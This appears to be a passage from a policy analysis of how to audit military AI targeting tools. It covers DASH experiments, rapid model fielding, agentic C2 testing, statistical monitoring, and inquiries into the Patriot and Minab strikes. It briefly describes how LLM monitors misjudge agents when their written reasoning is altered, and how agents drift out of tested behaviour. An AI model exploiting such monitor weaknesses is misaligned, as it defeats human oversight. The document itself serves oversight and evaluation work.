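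DASH 3 produced the most impressive comparison. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, reports figures of 97 and 48 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, acknowledged its limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems, one hour to solve them and unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could read them, while the operators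 had to absorb about 20 pages of the same material themselves.

The headline also compares the best tool with the typical human result, so some of the tool's lead could be luck. If six tools were equally good, each with a true rate of 80 per cent, and judges marked 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 89 per cent on average. That much luck cannot explain the whole gap between 48 and 97, but a fair report would give every tool's score or compare the best tool with the best human team. The published accounts do not state how many plans the Air Force judged, or whether the judges knew which ones a machine had written.

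Generating courses of action, the task tested, is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, according to Ohlund, who also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Human operators had to add the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent it. The results show that software can very quickly write plausible plans for an unfamiliar problem if somebody has prepared the data well, but not that it would beat an experienced staff at its usual work.

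The 2026 experiments were more ambitious. In May the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools in an exercise called MASH. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that Ohlund said early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" but that analysis was continuing. The statement included no error rate. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that another DASH in July put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew, and that researchers collected data on the crew's workload. Workload is worth measuring because an officer with less to remember may check more carefully. The office that develops these tools also leads the experiments and announces the results, so an independent auditor should ask for the raw scores.

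### Metrics of mission impact

The Department of Defense's January 2026 AI strategy created a set of priority deployments, called pace-setting projects, that could have produced better public evidence. Kane and Chaudhry report that the under secretary for research and engineering personally reviews metrics for these projects every month. The Department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations, and by mid-August it had made no statement about the projects' status.

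Metrics of this kind may measure a system's effect on the mission without measuring correctness. According to Probasco, the general who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps judged its developers by "mission achievement" and not by whether they had finished parts of the software on schedule. That was a sensible change, but the achievement was efficiency in targeting, which a command could improve by approving more targets with less checking. With each figure for speed, the Department should publish an error figure for the same period, such as the share of approved targets that later proved wrong.

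### Benchmarks and the test of use

CSIS researchers Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that the Department lacks a systematic way to benchmark AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that evaluators can use to compare models. Most existing benchmarks suit commercial uses and seldom include the deception and missing information that officers face in war. Security benchmarks tend to cover narrow subjects such as cyberattacks.

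General benchmarks can be a poor guide. Kane and Chaudhry cite one on which leading language models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, while the DASH 3 team observed no invented answers from tools that worked with prepared data. Neither result shows how a model would handle a targeting cell's documents. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Department relies on benchmarks provided by suppliers, so it can't easily check their claims.

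Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that use is also a test, and a more realistic one. Maven's history partly supports this. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps tried new versions in exercises about every 90 days. In Somalia, as Kraus recounts, special forces found the first version useless and disconnected it, and no benchmark would have revealed the problem sooner.

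Users can judge only what they notice. Soldiers can see a detector put boxes around rocks, but they may never learn about a launcher it missed. Vivid successes can also distort their opinion, because a rescued mission is easier to remember than an error rate. During one raid, Maven's software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had overlooked, at a time when most of its detections were wrong.

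Operational use is a proper test of a system when someone records the outcomes. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find possible targets for Ukraine, and it passed on 267 of them on its busiest day. If Ukrainian forces had reported what they found at each location, the corps could have calculated how often Maven and its analysts were right against a real enemy. Kraus reports only the number of targets passed on. A benchmark would still be useful alongside such records, because evaluators can give the same cases to an old version, a new version and a group of analysts, which they can't do in a war.

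## Auditing systems that change after they are approved

An audit opinion describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. The 18th Airborne Corps's 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts, for example, is weak evidence about Maven today, because the Department of Defense has since changed the platform's language models and given many more people access.

A new model version is the most obvious reason for an audit opinion to become outdated, but this can also happen while the model stays the same. A command may connect a new data feed, such as video from an ally's drones, whose camera footage the detector has never processed. The enemy may change its camouflage. New users may trust the output more than the officers in the original test did, and their number can grow quickly. The Department of War reports that more than 1.6 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its general-purpose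 AI portal, in the first six months. An AI agent may also store notes from earlier tasks that affect its later work.

Kapusta and colleagues therefore want any declaration of a system's assurance to depend on continuing work, including retesting at regular intervals or after particular events.

### The 30-day rule

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its chief digital and AI office to agree on a schedule with suppliers so that the Department can field the newest models within 30 days of their release. The strategy makes meeting that schedule a primary criterion for buying models, but does not require every command to adopt each one.

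The argument for the rule is that forces should not work with models that are months or years old. If a new model misses fewer launchers, each week of delay leaves officers with the worse one. But the strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the Department must eliminate. It created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An auditor should ask for that board's decisions, because a waived test produces no evidence.

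President Trump reinforced the policy in June through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Its public text does not contain the one-month deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry describe. Agencies must also ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. Auditors can use this rule as a criterion. The memorandum gave officials until early October to submit standard test methods for review.

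Thirty days is enough time for some checks. Evaluators who already have a labelled test set could run a new detector through it in a day or two, then spend a week on an exercise with planted errors. A silent trial of several weeks would use up the rest of the month and leave no time to fix a fault. Evaluators also could not easily build a large test set from scratch. They would need 1,440 cases to tell 84 per cent accuracy from 80, and labelling them would take 480 hours of work if two reviewers each spent 10 minutes on every case.

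The Department has often moved more slowly than the rule provides for. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Grok and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026, in an integration that Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) describes as long-anticipated. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorisation to operate on the Department's networks can take 12 to 18 months.

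That authorisation concerns whether software endangers the network, but secure software can still mislabel a lorry. Kane and Chaudhry would grant provisional security approval by default to models that change often, but keep accuracy testing as a separate check that nobody may relax. This is a sensible way to save time. They add that haste can be self-defeating, because officers bypass tools whose failures they do not understand.

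### Agent Network and the assumptions behind testing

Changes are hardest to track in AI agents, which the Department of War is now bringing into targeting. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight.

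The January strategy set the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. An auditor would need to find out which of those steps the agents now perform. Counting the agents may also be difficult, since personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of them on GenAI.mil in six months. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge.

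Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether existing methods can support promises like the Department's. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices depend on, and sorted the assumptions into four groups.

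| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one; they know the inputs in advance; they know every connected tool and database | Agents devise new actions, choose their own sources and may gain tools after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process; results stay valid until someone declares a change; the objective is fixed | Small differences accumulate over many steps; memory changes behaviour; agents reorder their priorities |
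| Composability | Tests of the parts show how the whole will behave | One agent's output becomes another's input, and nobody specified it in advance |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | Agents are opaque, change over time and may act faster than anyone can follow |

In one of the study's imagined scenarios, an agent maintains a map of ships for a naval task group. It chooses which radars, aircraft and submarines to query, so the completeness of the map depends partly on the agent being tested. If testers change the weather, the agent may query different sensors, which makes it harder to tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors caused an error.

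The agent also keeps information from one watch to the next. Suppose it infers on Monday that a ship is hostile and stores this beside what the radar detected. On Tuesday a new officer inherits both and cannot tell the inference from the observation. The stored inference may also affect how the agent interprets the ship's next move. Nobody has installed a new version, so nothing prompts a new test, and the official record still lists the system as unchanged. Wiping the memory every night would return the agent to the state that was tested but remove the continuity the navy wanted.

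In another scenario, a planning agent gives separate parts of a campaign to three other agents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each may return a sound plan, but the three plans may be based on different positions for the same troops. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict. Two staffs could also give the system the same problem and receive different plans without either making a mistake.

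The more steps a plan has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each step in a 20-step plan has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, only 67 per cent of such plans will have no errors. In practice the steps are not independent, because each builds on the last, so evaluators have to run the whole task many times to measure how often it succeeds.

In an assurance case for a system that changes after approval, the argument connecting the test results to the claim may fail even when both are sound, because the agents in use may no longer behave like the ones tested.

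### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues find no support in the public record for a broad claim that an agent system will behave acceptably. They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods behind them mature:

- **A limited role.** The ministry trusts the agent for one task under stated conditions, such as mapping ships in a particular sea. Makers of self-driving cars limit their claims in a similar way, but roads change less than battlefields and do not contain an enemy.
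- **Correct steps.** Evaluators check the path as well as the final answer. An agent that correctly labels the lorry without consulting the no-strike list has still failed.
- **Enforced rules.** Separate software blocks forbidden actions before they happen. It could, for example, stop an agent from submitting a nomination that lacks a second source.
- **Known variation.** Evaluators repeat a task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and measure how much the results differ.

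An auditor can turn each of these into a criterion. Enforced rules are the easiest to test, because an evaluator can try to break them. But a rule that requires a second source cannot ensure that that source is accurate.

The study did not assess whether people can supervise these agents. That would require experiments with human operators, which its 240 practices did not cover, and a stable record of the system's performance to compare with operators' trust in it. The study concludes that, until there are criteria for judging supervision, a promise of human oversight is based on an operator being present rather than on evidence that the operator can supervise the agent. Planted-error exercises could supply some of that evidence, provided that officers review the agent's steps as well as its final recommendation.

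Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems they warn about from how agents and test methods work, and ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may already have solutions.

### When to audit again

A ministry should decide in advance which events make old evidence unreliable. Otherwise, each programme office will have to judge whether its own change is important enough to delay its own release. The following list would suit a target-nomination tool:

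| Event | Evidence now in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates, and how far officers rely on the tool | Repeat the fixed test before release |
| New data feed or connected tool | Results for the old inputs | Run the same cases with and without it |
| New command, region or type of user | Local error rates and reliance rates | Check a local sample and repeat the planted-error exercise |
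| Growing memory | Whether earlier trials still represent the agent | Compare the agent with a frozen copy |
| Enemy changes its methods | The share of targets missed | Add recent imagery to the test |
| Error rate passes a set limit | All results for that function | Restrict its use and find the cause |

The frozen copy, which Richard and colleagues call a reference twin, keeps the model, settings and starting memory that the ministry approved. Evaluators regularly give it and the working agent the same sample of live inputs. Suppose the frozen copy flags between 17 and 23 of 100 vehicles as launchers on repeated runs, while the working agent flags 30. The difference is too large to be ordinary variation, so something the agent has stored or connected to has probably changed its behaviour. The agent may have learned something true about the enemy, so evaluators still need ground truth to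 decide which is right.

Not every change needs a full audit. The study suggests plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration allows for medical devices. A ministry might let a supplier correct a map symbol without a new test, but require one before the supplier changes the confidence score at which the tool nominates a target.

Evidence also needs an expiry date, because some changes happen too gradually to trigger a re-test. A measured error rate might expire after 90 days or at the next model change, whichever comes first. One named official should be responsible for renewing it. If it expires during a battle, a senior commander could sign a short extension that lists what has not been re-tested. Officials should count these extensions, because granting them routinely would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

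The ministry should run this process, and the auditor should check that it works, because an auditor who approved every release would later have to judge their own approvals. To check the process, the auditor should choose 10 recent changes, some from the supplier's notices and some from the system's logs, and find out whether each led to the required test.

### Testing, releasing and withdrawing a version

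A fixed set of test cases lets evaluators compare versions over several years. The supplier should never receive the cases. Even without them, a supplier that gets a detailed score after every attempt can adjust the model until the score rises, without making it better at the real task. Evaluators can limit this by reporting only broad results and by using some cases only rarely. They also need to add recent cases, since a set from 2024 will not contain the enemy's latest decoys.

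An updated system can make new errors even when its average score improves. Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one labels 920 correctly. The new version may have corrected 80 of the old errors and introduced 60 new ones. Officers may have learned to distrust the old version on vehicles in shadow, but they have no experience with the new errors. Evaluators should examine the 60 cases individually and tell officers about any pattern before the new version is released.

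The ministry can then release the new version in stages. It might run for a week with its outputs hidden, then go to one targeting cell, and reach the others only if the first cell's error rate stays below a preset limit. Staged release exposes fewer decisions to faults, but it is slow to reveal rare ones. A cell that handles 20 nominations a day would need about 15 days to accumulate the 299 error-free cases needed to rule out an error rate above 1 per cent.

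If the version fails, the command needs to restore the previous one. This is called rollback, and it is possible only if the ministry has kept the previous version and it still works with current data feeds. Staff should practise rollback before they need it. With an agent, restoring the old model may not be enough, because the faulty version may have written false conclusions into memory, and other agents may have copied them into summaries. The command should trace those copies and recheck every open target file that the faulty version influenced.

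### How quickly monitoring finds a problem

Once a system is in use, evaluators can check a random sample every week and raise an alarm if it contains too many errors. Suppose a tool's normal error rate is 10 per cent and evaluators check 200 outputs a week. They should expect 20 errors, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.2

A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations above the expected number of errors. Here that is 20 + 3 × 4.2, or about 32.7, so the alarm sounds at 33 errors. If the tool has not changed, the alarm sounds by chance in about one week in 340.

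Suppose an update raises the true error rate to 15 per cent. Evaluators will find 30 errors in an average week, which is below the limit. The chance of finding 33 or more in a given week is about 30 per cent, so detection takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.30 weeks, or a little over three. The chance that the alarm will not have gone off after three weeks is about one in three.

At an error rate of 30 per cent, the alarm would almost certainly sound in the first week, but at 12 per cent it would take about six months on average. Adding up the excess errors from week to week is a better way to detect such a small, lasting rise.

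A delay of three weeks does much more damage in a war than in peacetime. US forces struck about 340 targets a day during the war with Iran. If every target had depended on this tool, the rise in its error rate from 10 to 15 per cent would have produced, on average, nearly 400 additional wrong nominations before an alarm. Officers might have rejected some of them, but the pace would have left less time to do so. The campaign lasted 38 days, long enough for five weekly checks, and there is about a one-in-six chance that none of them would have triggered an alarm.

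The ministry can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms or by checking more outputs:

| Outputs checked | Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Average delay | Extra errors at 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a week | 33 errors | One in about 6.5 years | 23 days | 390 |
| 200 a week | 29 errors | One in about 8 months | 12 days | 200 |
| 200 a day | 33 errors | About one a year | 3 days | 55 |

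Lowering the limit to 29 halves the delay and adds few false alarms, so a command at war should probably accept them. Daily checks are better still but need many more people. If two analysts each spend 10 minutes on every output, checking 200 outputs a day takes 67 hours of their combined time. The command wants those analysts for targeting, and the Department is already short of testers. The number of checks should still rise with the number of targets, because a weekly sample size chosen in peacetime covers a much smaller share of decisions in a war.

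These delays hold only if reviewers know at once whether each output was wrong. If the ground truth takes two weeks to arrive, the alarm comes two weeks later. Errors that share a cause, such as an outdated map, also make the number of errors vary more from week to week than the formula allows for, which can set off more false alarms.

A language model could judge the outputs faster than people, but Richard and colleagues advise against relying on such judges for certification. They cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. A command could use a model to suggest extra cases for review, and keep human reviewers for the random sample that determines whether the alarm is raised.

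## Investigating a harmful decision after the event

Monitoring can reveal that a tool's error rate has risen, but finding out why a particular strike killed the wrong people requires an inquiry into that decision. Suppose the imaginary lorry turns out to have carried drilling pipes, and the strike also killed a family in the house beside the road. The investigators should come from outside both the command that approved the strike and the programme office, because either may be at fault.

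### Preserving and rebuilding the decision

Investigators should first stop routine deletion of records. They need the decision record, the original video, the no-strike map as it stood at the time of the decision, staff messages and the shift roster. They also need the exact version of the software used, including its settings and any memory an agent had built up. They should contact the supplier on the day they start, because it may replace the model within weeks. If the old version is gone, they can test only a substitute and should say so in their report.

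Some findings cannot wait for the report. If the map is out of date, other commands using it need a warning that night.

The investigators then reconstruct, minute by minute, what was on each person's screen, what else the person could have opened and how long they had. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes case as an example of too little trust, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, treats the same case as automation bias and writes that the ship's combat system marked the airliner with a fighter's icon. These accounts imply opposite remedies, and investigators need a record of what each display showed to choose between them.

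Next, the investigators run the same inputs through the saved software. If the detector labels the pipes a launcher every time, the error is repeatable. A language model's output may vary, so they should run it many times. If 12 of 100 summaries leave out an analyst's doubt about the lorry, the omission was a foreseeable fault. If the original output never reappears, they may have the wrong version or be missing an input.

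### Testing what would have happened otherwise

To find out whether the software's output mattered, investigators can adapt the planted-error exercise to this one case, using officers who do not know about the strike and giving each of them one version at random. These results are invented:

| Version of the case | Officers who approve the strike, of 40 |
|---|---|
| As it was | 32 (80%) |
| Label removed | 12 (30%) |
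| Label corrected to "lorry, load unknown" | 10 (25%) |
| House correctly shown as occupied | 8 (20%) |

The wrong label raised approvals by 50 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 31 to 69.

This does not prove that the label caused the real officer's approval. Of 100 similar officers, 80 would approve with the label and 30 without it. At most 30 of those 80 would have approved anyway, so at least 50 approved because of the label. At most 70 approved because of it, since only 70 of the 100 would refuse without it. The chance that the label made the difference for a typical officer who approved is therefore between 63 and 88 per cent, before allowing for the small sample. This range may not apply to the real officer, who may have been more careful or more tired than most.

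Removing the label prevents 50 approvals in 100 and correcting the map prevents 60, which together exceed the 80 there were to prevent. The two effects overlap because many officers approved only when both errors were present. Investigators should therefore not divide the cause into percentages that add up to 100.

If the strike is famous, most officers will recognise it. Investigators then have to use similar cases with different details, which makes the result less certain.

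### Separating the faults

| Fault | What it might be in the lorry's case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The map shows an occupied house as empty | Trace the entry to its source, correct it and repeat the case |
| Model | The detector mistakes pipes for a launcher | Run the saved version on similar images with known loads |
| Interface | One click makes the target appear as "confirmed" | Show officers the same facts in another layout |
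| Staffing | One analyst had 60 nominations to check in an hour | Compare rosters with review times, and repeat the case with more time |
| Command | A commander told staff to skip the second source | Read orders and messages, and interview both sides |

Investigators must test the model under the same conditions as on the day of the decision. Air Force Times reports that Maven was about 60 per cent accurate overall in the 2024 figures, but less than 30 per cent accurate in conditions such as bad weather. It also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting model that was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. A general blamed that model's poor performance on its training data.

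### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, examined the system's performance and published a summary of its classified report.

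The batteries operated largely automatically, and Kane and Chaudhry write that this conditioned operators to trust the system's outputs unconditionally. They add that, according to the board, operators had no way to question the sensors when the system's assumptions no longer held. SpaceNews reports that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and wanted troops to have a larger role in choosing targets. The board also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that the batteries could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors.

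Excessive trust is therefore only part of the explanation. Operators who doubted the system had little to check it against, so training them to be more sceptical would not have been enough. They also needed better identification equipment and information from other sensors.

Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board wrote that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Investigators should always ask who already knew about a weakness and what they did about it. The answer may shift responsibility from the operator on duty to officials who left the problem unsolved for years.

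### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

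Counts of the dead differ. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) put the toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren, and noted in July that the Department of Defense had issued no official statement. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) and 24 other senators' offices gave a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

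The Department has investigated the strike, but by mid-October it had not published the results. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings to the command in April. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that it was delayed because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, though commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the inquiry's report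 had been almost finished for months and would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

The public evidence points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about severely outdated intelligence for "expediency".

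Software might have caught the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list built up over decades. Reviewers normally check such targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, but that depends on the task. An image comparison might have found the new wall, while a language model given only the old database entry could have repeated the error.

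Investigators could test the claim by running the comparison tool on the images available before the strike, for the school and for several hundred other old targets. If the tool flagged half the other sites as well as the school, it would have given reviewers little help.

Maven may still have played a part, because Central Command used it to prioritise targets. The system could have moved the base up the list or displayed old data without its warning. The main unknowns are specific enough for records to settle:

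| Fault | What reports suggest | What is unknown | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The target database still listed a military site | Who reviewed the entry after 2019, and what they saw | Edit history and access logs |
| Model | No known mistaken detection | Whether Maven or a language model ranked or summarised the target | Maven's logs and software versions for that day |
| Interface | Warnings about old data existed | Who saw them, and how prominent they were | Alert logs and copies of the screens |
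| Staffing | Too few trained targeting specialists | How many people checked the target, and for how long | Rosters and review times |
| Command | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Who decided, and whether anyone ordered the optional check of the intelligence | Orders, approvals and requests for checks |

Investigators could also use these records to test whether changing one factor would have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the target if they had known it was a school, so a corrected database entry would probably have prevented the strike. Removing Maven's ranking might have changed nothing if planners intended to hit the whole base that day anyway. The records could answer most of the questions in the table if the command kept them, although President Trump has said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

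### One strike and the error rate

The inquiry into Minab cannot show how often US forces struck the wrong target. One school out of 13,000 targets is 0.008 per cent, but that is the error rate only if every other strike was correct. Investigators also chose this case because of its terrible outcome, and a wrong strike on an empty warehouse might never be investigated.

The Patriot figures have a similar limit. Fox News reported that the batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. With the two friendly aircraft, that makes 11 shootdowns, of which 18 per cent were mistakes. A pilot could not use that percentage to judge the danger of flying past a battery, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and did not fire on.

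Combining many inquiries can reveal common causes. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. This research doesn't give an error rate per strike, because it leaves out the strikes that went as intended.

An audit of error rates cannot assign blame. Suppose auditors find 50 wrong targets among 1,000 with outdated intelligence, and 10 among 1,000 similar targets with current intelligence. Outdated intelligence probably accounts for about 40 of the 50 errors, but the auditors cannot tell from the rates which 40. Nor can they tell what a particular commander knew, whether that commander had time to check, or whose job it was to update the file. Similarly, the disputed 10 per cent error rate for Lavender cannot show whether the officer who approved one strike was negligent.

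Auditors can use an inquiry's findings to decide where to measure next. After Minab, they could list every target that commanders approved despite the same warning, then check a random sample against new imagery and reports from the ground. That would help show whether the school was an isolated case.

### Missing records of civilian harm

Such an audit needs reliable records of what strikes did, and the Department has been losing the means to produce them. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the Department had fully met none of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm. It was supposed to meet them by the end of September 2025.

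By February 2025, the evaluators had judged six or seven of the objectives mostly complete (the report gives both numbers). That month, senior officials proposed large cuts. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the Department had already stopped work. The Army ended funding for a platform that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard format, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs.

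Two gaps matter especially to auditors of targeting software. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as which questions to answer and which sources to consult. It also had not standardised the level of certainty intelligence must reach before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. One command's "confirmed" civilian death or "identified" target may therefore rest on weaker evidence than another's.

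The Joint Staff disputed several findings, but the inspector general replied that it had supplied no new evidence. The under secretary for policy argued that the Department already complied with the law and did not need a plan to ensure compliance. Both of the report's recommendations remain unresolved. Although the inspector general has a legal right to records, policy officials also refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

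A former Pentagon official called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage, according to The Intercept. The same article notes that the commander of the war in Iran said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The article suggests that the defunded database could have helped, but it could not have done so immediately because users who tested the platform had found it unusable. In 2021, the inspector general had warned that Central Command's reports on civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions.

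The evaluators finished their work in September 2025, so their findings are not evidence about the Minab strike, but they affect any comparison of targeting before and after the spread of AI. Suppose a command carries out 1,000 strikes before adopting new software and 1,000 afterwards, and 10 per cent harm civilians in each period. Staff assess 600 of the earlier strikes but, because of cuts, only 150 of the later ones, so they record 60 harmful strikes in the first period and 15 in the second. The ministry could then announce that harm had fallen by 75 per cent, although the actual rate had not changed.

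Dividing by the number of strikes assessed gives the correct 10 per cent in both periods, but only if staff chose those strikes at random. If they mainly assessed strikes that journalists had already reported, the rate would be too high.

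## What auditors have found in defence ministries so far

The inspector general's report on civilian harm is one of the few public audits that bear directly on targeting. Most published audits of military AI cover the offices that write the rules, their staff and their lists of systems.

### Responsible AI in the US Department of Defense

In October 2026 GAO reported on how the Department of Defense implements and oversees its policy on responsible AI. The review was requested in a Senate report on the defence authorisation bill and took about two years. GAO relied mainly on policy documents, officials' statements and a survey.

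The chief digital and AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies apply it to their own systems with support from the office's Responsible AI Division. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline regulatory barriers. Those aims can conflict, because thorough testing may delay a system.

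The division has few people for either task. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorised the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials thought it unlikely that the division would fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Since August 2025 the whole AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The same under secretary now has a leading role in Maven's transition and authorises its use, so the staff who promote responsible AI answer to an official with a stake in delivering Maven.

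The Department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from different organisations are supposed to solve shared problems. It did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other organisations as it built its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter to define its members' responsibilities or how often they must meet. As of April 2026, 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished.

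The count of 378 AI use cases is probably too low. EconoTimes reports that officials told GAO they were still seeking information and expected the true number to be higher. Even a complete count would not show how much the armed forces depend on AI. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, so the number would not change if twice as many officers used the same detector.

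The 10 organisations in GAO's survey included the military services, Special Operations Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and each answered questions about one use case. The projects included target recognition and a tool to counter camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

| Survey item | Organisations answering yes, of 10 |
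|---|---|
| They had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in guidance | 9 |
| They had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| They had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Some requirements for the system matched the responsible-AI tenets | At most 6 |

More organisations had an oversight body than had identified the risks it should oversee, but with only 10 cases, that pattern may not hold across the Department. The respondents were also describing their own systems, and some of their answers concern plans. When asked whether anyone would monitor the outputs, three organisations said they did not know and the rest said yes. An auditor could test a yes by asking for last month's monitoring results and what staff did about them.

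Two of the survey's written answers are especially relevant to targeting software. The Marine Corps said the Department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where most targeting work is done. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. The survey ended in August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed, so the answers may no longer describe current practice.

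GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Department agreed to both by email, but GAO lists no completion date.

### The inspector general's evaluation of the AI office

Two years earlier, the DoD Inspector General had found related problems. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) was meant to cover the office's strategy and policy and how well it bought and developed AI products. The evaluators decided that the missing policy was serious enough to need their full attention, so they dropped the products and said they would consider examining them later. The choice was defensible, but it removed the part of the evaluation most likely to produce evidence about whether the tools worked.

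The evaluators read documents and interviewed officials. The deputy secretary had required a directive defining the office's role by 1 June 2022. Two years after that deadline, the evaluators found that the directive, its accompanying instruction and the plan for carrying out the Department's 2023 AI strategy were all still drafts. Officials said that the directive needed a great deal of coordination, that too few people worked on publishing policy, and that the strategy had taken longer to finish than they expected.

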